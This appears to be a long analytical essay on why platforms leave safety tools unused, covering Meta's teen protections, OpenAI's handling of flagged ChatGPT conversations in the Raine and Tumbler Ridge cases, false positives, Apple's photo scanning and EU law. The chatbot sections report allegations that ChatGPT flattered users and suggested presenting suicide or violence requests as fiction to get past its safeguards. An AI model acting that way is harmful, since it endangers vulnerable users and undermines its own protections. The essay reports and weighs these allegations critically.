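Here $p_1$ is the probability of one response, such as a like, and $w_1$ is its weight. The plaintiffs quote an employee who complained that an angry reaction counted four times as much as a like, although Zuckerberg had suggested that people could use it to show dislike. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reaction, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of an angry reaction. The first scores 0.14 and the second 0.24, so users see the second post, which is more likely to anger them.

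Moving to a ranked feed led people to spend 40% more time in the app each day, but later gains were much smaller. One employee celebrated the ranking team for adding 0.1% to the number of daily users every six months. At that rate, a safety change that loses 2% of users cancels ten years of the team's work. A growth team, whose job is to increase the number of users, will see such a change as a disaster.

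Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. The limit was 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general, and the plaintiffs conclude that Meta protected teenagers less. Meta's expert called that reading plausible. Engineers may instead have set a wider limit for teenagers to avoid reacting to random changes, since measurements of a smaller group are noisier.

Managers treated some protections as a "one-way door" because withdrawing a safety feature looks bad. For that reason, the team behind Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, could not test it as the default for new teenage users. Ordinary features are less risky to test because a company can quietly remove any that lose users.

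### Private accounts for teenagers

Only approved followers can see a private Instagram account's posts. In autumn 2019 Meta interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended that all teenagers start with private accounts, with limits on who could tag them or add them to group messages. Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect, and one reply was that it would "likely smash engagement".

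By spring 2020 the growth team had estimated that making accounts private by default would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. In April, Meta told its researchers that it would not create any new default settings for private accounts. Another internal document estimated that private defaults would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages.

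That is almost two billion a year, or about 1,300 for every teenage user lost. Unwanted interactions range from spam to sexual approaches by adults. The brief does not explain how Meta made the estimate or how many teenagers it expected to switch back to a public account. Even if only one in a hundred interactions was serious, Meta would have prevented 13 serious ones for each user it lost.

Meta considered the proposal again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch it that year.

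Some employees doubted that private defaults would do much good. One member of the growth team wrote that the idea was never really about safety, and another employee said the version Meta eventually launched had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". In April 2020 the well-being researchers themselves defended the existing settings in an internal note, arguing that new users form good connections with people they don't know. According to the plaintiffs, managers had asked the researchers for a story to fit a decision already made.

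Five departments thought the tool worked, although if the doubters were right, Meta did not leave a working tool unused. Meta publicly agreed with the departments a year later, when its *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) called private accounts "the best way" to stop young people hearing from adults they don't know.

Meta introduced the 2021 changes in two stages, though the plaintiffs treat them as a single launch. In March, Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. In July, it began making new Instagram accounts private by default for people under 16, or under 18 in some countries. Teenagers who already had public accounts received only a notification about the benefits of going private.

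Meta explained that some young creators want a public account to build a following. That interest is legitimate, but a private default still lets them switch to a public account. In Meta's tests, eight in ten young people accepted the private setting.

The March limit on messages had large gaps. In February 2022 Meta found that adults were still sending half of the message requests teenagers received, partly because the block did not cover senders who had given no age or whose age Meta could not predict. This was more an engineering failure than a refusal to act. Private defaults have a similar weakness because they miss teenagers who registered as adults, and Meta knew that at least 30% to 40% had done so.

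Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and, by the end of that year, had extended private defaults to existing teenage users. Its researcher had recommended this five years earlier. The plaintiffs multiply a daily figure of 5.4 million by 365 and conclude that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. They do not specify that every sender counted in the 5.4 million was an adult, so the total may be too high. But it covers only one year, and teenagers with existing public accounts waited more than four years for private defaults.

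### Like counts, beauty filters and appearance comparison

In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a test of hiding the number of likes on posts. Staff called it Project Daisy. In the tests, users were "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves" and compared like counts less often. Advertising revenue also fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta shelved the change in 2020 and released it the following year as a setting that users had to find for themselves.

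Project Daisy may not have helped as much as the brief suggests. "Significantly" here appears to mean statistically detectable, and the plaintiffs do not give the size of the effect. Georgia Wells, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021 that staff had also told Zuckerberg they saw no change in overall measures of well-being. Both findings can be true if people compared themselves less but felt much the same about their lives. Meta would then have given up a small benefit to avoid a small loss, a closer decision than the one over private accounts.

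The evidence on beauty filters came from experts rather than a trial. In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 specialists. A large majority recommended keeping the ban, citing known effects on body image and mental health. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, on condition that Instagram did not promote the filters in its gallery. An internal document listed growth among the key considerations and included a warning that users might go elsewhere. One executive told Zuckerberg in writing that lifting the ban was the wrong decision. The executive's daughter had been in hospital partly because of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

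A ban for teenagers only would have left adults free to choose, but it would have missed many teenagers because in April 2020 Meta had an age for only about 55% of Instagram's users.

Instagram staff also worked on a classifier to detect posts likely to make people feel worse about their looks, so that the company could stop recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. For one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations on Explore, Instagram's page of suggested content. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project, and that the data scientist and the engineer who had worked on it quit. The plaintiffs give neither the classifier's error rate nor Mosseri's reasons, so this case is weaker evidence of a conflict with engagement.

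### Facebook's news feed

Facebook had faced the same choice over political posts and news. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used them in The Wall Street Journal to describe a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts. Facebook meant the change to encourage conversation between friends, but it gave heavy weight to comments and reshares, and the company's researchers found that it rewarded outrage.

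Staff proposed removing an extra boost for posts the system expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook removed it for political and health content in 2020. According to a manager's notes, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it meant a material loss of the interactions the 2018 change was meant to increase.

After the US election in November 2020, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, which made established news organisations more visible. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in The New York Times that some employees wanted to keep the change. Rosen replied that Facebook had never planned to make it permanent. A company might reasonably hesitate to favour certain publishers permanently, so ending this emergency measure is weak evidence that Facebook put engagement first.

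The same article describes another experiment, in which Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and showed those posts to fewer people. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. Users' ideas of what is bad for the world are a rough guide to harm, but Facebook chose that measure.

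### Tools that few people switch on

Several of these protections survived as optional settings. This costs a company very little engagement, because hardly anyone uses them.

| Optional tool on Instagram | Share of users who turned it on |
|---|---|
| Limit on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |
| Quiet Mode, which silences notifications | 0.26% |
| Take a Break | 0.45% |
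| Hidden like counts, soon after launch | 0.72% |
| Hidden like counts, January 2023 to March 2025 | 3.48% of young users |

The figures come from Meta documents that the plaintiffs cite. Before launching Take a Break, Meta predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it. Meta told the public that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on, which may well be true of the few who set it. If the reminder had been on by default and four-fifths of users had kept it, as they did with the private setting, it would have reached nearly 180 times as many people.

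George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, told a jury in August 2026 that his team had argued for making the reminder automatic for younger teenagers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that the proposal did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". According to The Jerusalem Post, Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, also testified that the company knew fewer people would use the reminder if it was optional. Sworn testimony in open court is better evidence than a sentence from a sealed document. The reminder has been on by default for teenagers since 2024.

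Turning a tool on by default does not guarantee that it works. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a daily limit of 60 minutes, which they could get past by entering a code. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. The documents showed that in tests the tool cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which suggests that most teenagers either ignored the limit or never reached it. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok said that the lawsuit quoted outdated documents out of context.

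Parental controls need two people to act, and few families use them. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's, or 2% of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on the app. Naomi Nix reported in The Washington Post the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022.

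Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from protective defaults and towards tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Some parents may have looked at these controls and decided not to use them because they trusted their children. But the children with the least involved parents probably get the least protection from the controls.

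### Tools that do not work as described

In March 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who became a whistleblower, set up test Teen Accounts and tried Instagram's safety tools one by one. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, checked the results in June and July. The campaign group Fairplay published them in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

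*Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*, from tech360.tv, reports that only eight of 47 Instagram teen safety features were completely effective. Fairplay classed 64% as ineffective, which leaves about nine that partly worked. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, although Meta had promised in 2021 to stop this. Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading.

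From December 2025 to June 2026, the researchers from the two universities ran a larger audit, covering 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. According to Northeastern Global News, 35 passed, 34 were broken and nine were missing. The remaining eight therefore seem to have worked but been too hard to find. In an article for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers wrote that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenage accounts without any restrictions.

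Child-safety campaigners supported both projects. A test account can show that a tool fails, but not how often it fails for real teenagers. The companies could measure this with their own data, but *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found little evidence in platforms' public statements of whether the features reduce harm. The audits also don't show why a tool is broken, because a bug, neglect and deliberate weakening would all look the same to a tester.

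### Meta's replies

Meta says the plaintiffs have cherry-picked quotations to mislead. This objection is strongest against the sarcastic chat messages that fill the brief, since employees of any large company complain about its decisions. It is weaker against the adoption rates and growth forecasts, which Meta could rebut by publishing the source documents. Meta's own announcements confirm that it introduced private defaults for new users in 2021 and for existing users only after September 2024.

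Mosseri argued at the trial that there are "no silver bullets" and that Instagram has to do many things that add up (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a reasonable reply to the low use of a single tool, but it is less persuasive because several other tools in the table have even fewer users.

Meta also argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This is a fair objection to time limits, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. It applies less well to private accounts, because the growth team itself forecast that about 98% of daily teenage users would stay. Those users would have received fewer unwanted messages, even if the teenagers who left were no safer elsewhere.

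Meta has since adopted most of what its staff recommended. In a settlement with American states that Meta (2026) announced in August, it agreed to hide like counts from teenagers and keep their accounts private by default. It also agreed to block extreme makeup filters for them, in addition to the cosmetic surgery filters it already blocked. Better ways of estimating age have probably made such rules easier to apply than in 2020, but Meta did not need better estimates to give private accounts to teenagers who had stated their real age.

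## Chatbot conversations flagged and not acted on

A chatbot's moderation software, unlike Instagram's default settings for teenagers, has to classify individual messages. It can flag a user who writes about suicide or violence, but deciding how to respond is harder than with a scam advert. OpenAI faces lawsuits over two cases in which its software allegedly flagged a user months before people died.

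### What can follow a flag

A chatbot typically has two layers of protection. The model learns during training to refuse some requests, and classifiers in a moderation layer score each message for categories such as self-harm or violence. OpenAI offers such a tool to other developers as its Moderation API. Unless engineers connect the two layers, the model doesn't receive the scores, and the chatbot can answer a message that scores 95% for self-harm as it would any other.

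| Possible action | What a mistaken flag costs |
|---|---|
| Show a crisis line's number | Brief irritation |
| Refuse the request | A novelist or a nurse goes without an answer |
| End the conversation or close the account | Somebody loses a service they rely on |
| Pass the case to a human reviewer | A stranger reads private messages |
| Contact a parent | A teenager loses privacy, and possibly safety at home |
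| Contact the police | Officers arrive at the home of someone who planned nothing |

As with posts and adverts, a score that justifies a mild action, such as showing a helpline number, may be far too low to justify calling the police. Some actions can also backfire even when the flag is correct, such as ending a conversation with a suicidal person, which could leave them alone at the worst moment. The chatbot can avoid much of that risk by refusing to discuss suicide methods but continuing to talk.

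### The flags in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about it. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and picture Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, according to the complaint, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave him information about methods.

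A run of uncertain flags can be much stronger evidence than any one of them. If ten messages each had an independent 50% chance of being a real sign of danger, the chance that at least one was real would be

$$1-(1-0.5)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

A single innocent explanation, such as writing a novel, could account for all of one person's messages, so they are not independent evidence. Adam once said that he was building a character. But he had also told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts and sent photographs of his injuries, and its memory feature had recorded his age. A reviewer who saw all of this would have had little doubt that he was in danger.

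The last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm. A classifier that judges each picture separately can miss a danger that is obvious from earlier messages. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations and that doing so "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not analyse Adam's conversations this way.

The complaint attributes the scores to OpenAI's systems, but it does not explain how the lawyers obtained them before OpenAI had to hand over internal records. The lawyers may have run Adam's messages through the public Moderation API themselves. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's classifier could detect, but not whether it flagged the messages at the time.

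The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics. This is a fair comparison for questions about suicide methods, which ChatGPT could have refused in the same way. It is a weaker argument for ending the conversation, which could endanger the user in a way that refusing to print lyrics does not. The complaint is also slightly inconsistent about OpenAI's written rules for the model. It alleges in one place that they required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and in another that they only told it to "take extra care".

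### OpenAI's defence and what it changed

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that the chatbot had pointed him towards help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by getting round its safeguards, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*. OpenAI also cited risk factors that existed before he used ChatGPT, and Section 230, the American law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how representative the complaint's quotations are.

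The figure of 100 is consistent with the complaint, which accepts that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources. OpenAI kept repeating the mildest action in the table while the flags became more frequent. Someone who has ignored a helpline number fifty times probably won't call it the next time. The point about evasion is weaker because, in the conversations the complaint quotes, ChatGPT was the first to mention that Adam might be asking for a piece of writing, and he used that explanation soon afterwards.

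Courts have not yet decided whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths. Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that brought the Raines' case, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of them now form a single coordinated proceeding. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described bereaved families waiting for a San Francisco court to decide whether their claims could succeed.

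*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that, after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement about where its systems "can fall short". The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. About a month later it introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent when a reviewer sees signs of acute distress. It has also set up a council of outside experts.

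The alerts add two of the missing actions, human review and contact with a parent. But they work only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts, and few families had turned on similar controls on Instagram and Snapchat. OpenAI needed little time to add the alerts, which suggests that no major technical obstacle had prevented it from adding them earlier.

### Whether engagement explains the Raine case

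The complaint blames commercial pressure. It alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a memory, a human-like manner and a tendency to flatter to make users dependent on it. It also alleges that the company shortened safety testing to launch ahead of Google. By March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also accuse it of using flattery to increase engagement.

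This motive is plausible but less direct than at Meta. Adam had a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which costs the same however much the customer uses it. His extra hours used OpenAI's computing power and earned it no advertising revenue. Heavy use could still increase OpenAI's income later, because attached users keep subscribing and a large audience attracts investors. The *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint attributes the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion partly to the launch of GPT-4o.

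The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The complaint also cites no evidence comparable to Meta's growth forecasts for private accounts.

Poor testing may explain part of the failure. GPT-4o handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but its success rate fell to 73.5% in a later test with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI may therefore have believed the model was safer than it was, although it had good reason to test long conversations because its product invites them.

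Human review would also have required a large staff. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one reviewer could handle 500 cases a week, OpenAI would need over 2,000 reviewers. It could have started with the accounts that had the most flags and the highest scores, and Adam's would probably have been among them.

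Privacy is a good reason not to call the police about a suicidal teenager, and a reasonable one to limit human review. It doesn't explain why the flags apparently had no effect on ChatGPT's answers, since software can make a chatbot refuse more firmly without anybody reading the messages. If the complaint's figures reflect what OpenAI's software recorded at the time, the company left a working tool largely unused. The evidence that it did so to keep Adam engaged is much weaker.

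### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an adult at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

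The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

OpenAI did much more in the Tumbler Ridge case than it allegedly did for Adam Raine. Its software flagged the account, employees reviewed it, and the company shut it. OpenAI did not take the available action that would do the most harm if mistaken, and it gave a reason. The case is therefore weaker evidence that companies leave safety tools unused. The banned user later opened a second account without the company noticing, a different kind of failure that better detection of returning users might have prevented.

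OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures suggest that the model's own safeguards often worked. But that many refusals to one person are a warning sign, and if many of them came on the second account, OpenAI had another chance to notice her.

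The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, much as the Raines' lawyers allege it did with Adam. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the magazine did not describe its sources. OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting ChatGPT conversations selectively.

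### Why OpenAI did not call the police

Lost revenue from this customer can't explain OpenAI's decision not to call the police, because the company had already given up that revenue by closing the account.

The victims and their families allege a different motive, that OpenAI put its reputation first. Their lawsuits claim that Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, controlled the decision whether to refer the case. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved or that the investigators report to him (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). British Columbia is also suing. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested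 these claims.

A concern for reputation would be hard to separate from a concern for privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some would stop if they thought the company might pass their words to the police. That would hurt both OpenAI's business and users who need to talk about violent thoughts they will never act on. A mistaken referral can do serious harm, since a police visit may frighten a family or turn violent. OpenAI has not published how many accounts it had closed for similar messages without any violence following, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this account looked in June 2025.

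The stated threshold was flawed even without hindsight about this user. "Imminent" normally means about to happen, and the attack was eight months away, so OpenAI could have applied its rule correctly and still not reported a dangerous person. The rule also required OpenAI to judge the danger from the conversations alone, when the police may know much more. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A referral would have added to that history, but it is uncertain whether it would have prevented the attack, because the earlier visits did not.

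In late February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria for referring users. Staff can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI said it would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. The change confirms that the old threshold was a policy choice, not a technical limit. It doesn't prove that the old choice was unreasonable, since almost any company would lower its threshold after such an attack.

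### The dispute over a duty to warn

Many American states require psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, and it has asked a federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned.

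The comparison with therapists is only partly apt. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and sees a few dozen people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows them mostly through what they type. But OpenAI employed people to review such cases, and they had read enough to justify closing the account. A duty to refer credible threats that a company's staff have identified would be much narrower than a duty to find every threat.

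Political pressure on OpenAI has grown while the courts consider this. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits in September 2026, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By then OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia sued later that month. OpenAI wants the cases heard in the province, where it says much of the evidence is, but the province's attorney general argues that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

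OpenAI had also refused to give the province the conversations and asked the court to keep them sealed. The company cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on disclosing electronic communications, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In December Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered most of the quoted conversations made public, noting that neither the RCMP nor any other agency in the province had asked for secrecy. The quotations should give outsiders a better idea of what OpenAI's reviewers saw when they decided the risk was not credible and imminent.

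## Other reasons a working tool may go unused

OpenAI said its decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account was a judgement about risk, and other companies also give reasons for holding back that are unrelated to revenue. A tool may flag innocent people or intrude on private messages, and using it may be illegal in some places. The company may also have tried to use the tool but done so badly. These explanations are sometimes correct, so anyone who blames incentives has to show that they don't apply.

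### False positives when violations are rare

Suppose users upload a billion pictures, of which 10,000 break a rule. A detector catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pictures. It flags 9,900 pictures correctly and about a million wrongly, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of items break the rule, and the detector catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

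$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

Catching every violation would barely help, because it would add only 100 correct flags. Reducing $f$ to one in a million would leave about 1,000 wrong flags and raise the share of flags that are correct to 91%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of good and bad pictures, 99.9% of the original detector's flags would be correct, so engineers would not see the problem during testing.

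This is a strong argument against banning people automatically for rare violations, but a much weaker one for scam adverts, which are common. Meta estimated that about a tenth of its revenue came from scams and banned goods. If one advert in ten were a scam, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Human review removes most wrong flags only if people and software make different mistakes. Both can misjudge the same picture, as they did when a Californian father known as Mark shared photographs of his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. Google disabled his account in February 2021. The police investigation lasted nearly ten months and found that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

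EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Google's employees had agreed with the software. They also looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, and Google refused to restore his account even after he sent proof that the police had cleared him. Kashmir Hill reported in a New York Times article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he couldn't receive the security codes for other accounts without his old email address and phone number. A father in Texas had similar trouble the next day. Google told the press that its specialists consult paediatricians and that it reinstates accounts after errors, but Gizmodo pointed out that it had not reinstated these two men's accounts.

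Even a correct match can lead to a wrong accusation. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing it contained child abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, but Google still locked him out of his accounts for months.

Meta has had similar complaints on a larger scale. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people have said Meta banned them in error, some for supposed child sexual exploitation, and that more than 500 contacted the BBC. Nobody has checked how many are right, but the complaints make it easier to understand why Meta decided in 2021 not to let its classifiers delete suspected child abuse material automatically.

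Incentives can also push a company towards too much enforcement. A free account earns the company little, so $R$ in the threshold formula is small, and $F$ is small too if the company can ignore the owner's appeal. $L$ may be large because leaving an abuser in place damages the company's reputation. With invented values of $R=2$, $F=3$ and $L=97$, the company would close accounts that had only a 5% chance of breaking the rules.

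### Apple's plan to scan photographs on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a tool that would compare pictures on American iPhones with known child abuse images before the pictures were uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The tool could also recognise edited copies of known images, according to DW's *US: Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool* (2021). Most companies do this matching on their own servers, but matching on the phone can work even when a company can't read the files it stores.

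Critics objected that a phone that can search for the pictures on one list can search for those on another. A hash doesn't reveal the picture behind it, so the phone's owner couldn't easily find out what was on the list. EFF quoted Vladimir Cortés of Article 19, a free-expression group, who expected governments to use such a system to "silence dissent and critical expression".

Apple postponed its plan to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in iCloud Photos within a month of announcing it. It dropped the tool in December 2022, the same month it made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud Photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, later wrote that the company could not have built it "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy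 of our users". TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) adds that Apple feared the tool would create new openings for attackers and harm innocent people.

Apple had earlier said that it would refuse demands to use the tool for wider surveillance. *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noted that Neuenschwander's letter nevertheless cited the danger of such surveillance. Perhaps Apple had become less sure that it could refuse. Heer also doubted that the tool would have exposed a man who recorded himself abusing a child and kept some of the recordings in iCloud. Those recordings would have been new, so hash matching would have missed them.

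West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 for failing to detect child abuse material. Apple made 267 reports of such material in 2023, compared with 1.47 million from Google and over 30.6 million from Meta, according to *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, from the state attorney general's office. The attorney general, JB McCuskey, also alleges that Apple fell short of its reporting duties, according to JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026). The low number alone doesn't prove that Apple broke those duties, because the federal reporting duty doesn't require a company to search for the material.

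The three companies' figures are not directly comparable. People use Facebook and Instagram to share pictures widely, while most pictures in iCloud are private. Google also stores private photographs, but some of its reports come from public services such as YouTube. Even so, Google made about 5,500 times as many reports as Apple, and the obvious explanation is that Apple searched for much less.

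Privacy seems to explain Apple's withdrawal well. The company announced the tool before any law required it, faced detailed objections from experts and dropped it. Apple also advertises its products as private, so it had a commercial reason to withdraw too. The privacy argument is weaker for customers who didn't turn on the new encryption, which was optional when it launched. Apple could have matched their pictures on its servers, as Google does, without putting a scanner on anyone's phone.

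### The European rule on scanning private messages

For part of 2026, scanning private messages for child abuse material appears to have been illegal in the European Union. A 2002 directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It has applied to webmail and messaging apps since December 2020, so companies that already scanned messages needed an exemption. The EU granted a temporary one in 2021, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers could not agree to extend it, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026).

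A European Commission spokesperson had said that companies could no longer look for such material in private messages without a legal basis, according to heise online's *Chat control*. But a different law still made companies responsible for removing illegal content, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Irresponsible failure’* points out. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in a joint statement that they would carry on (Microsoft, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, 2026).

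The gap lasted almost four months. On 23 July the Council, which represents the member states, approved a new exemption that runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. As of early December 2026, companies may scan unencrypted private messages again, but no EU rule requires them to. The exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Under the exemption, a person must confirm newly discovered images and suspected grooming before the company reports them.

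Negotiators are due to discuss a permanent law on 8 December. At least nine countries want it to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) by the anoni.net community. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require advance approval. The two sides have provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages.

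Legal uncertainty seems to reduce scanning. The Commission's representative told member states that it is why some companies don't search at scale across the EU. But it can't explain weak enforcement on public posts or adverts, because the exemption concerns private communications. Legal uncertainty may matter more for intimate images of adults. The exemption is only for combating child sexual abuse, so a company apparently could not rely on it to check private messages in Europe against StopNCII's hashes.

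### Free expression

Companies that fear liability may remove lawful speech. In 2018, a pair of US laws known as SESTA-FOSTA made platforms liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. According to *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), many platforms responded by banning or restricting posts about consensual sex work and other legal sexual expression. Critics argue that the laws may have increased the danger to trafficking victims and sex workers.

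Error rates don't measure all of this damage. A company can count successful appeals against wrongful removals, but not the posts that people never wrote because they expected to lose their accounts. Some groups also lose more than others because their lawful speech looks more like a violation. A company that takes this seriously has a reason to keep its thresholds high even when removals cost it nothing.

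The argument applies much better to political speech and consensual pornography than to fraud. It is also a stronger argument for narrow rules than for weak enforcement of the rules a company has chosen to keep. For example, X allows consensual pornography, but its policy forbids nonconsensual nudity.

### Evasion and incompetence

Users can edit an image to get past hash matching, as Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues note in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). A company whose users do this needs a better tool, and using the old one more strictly may only add false positives.

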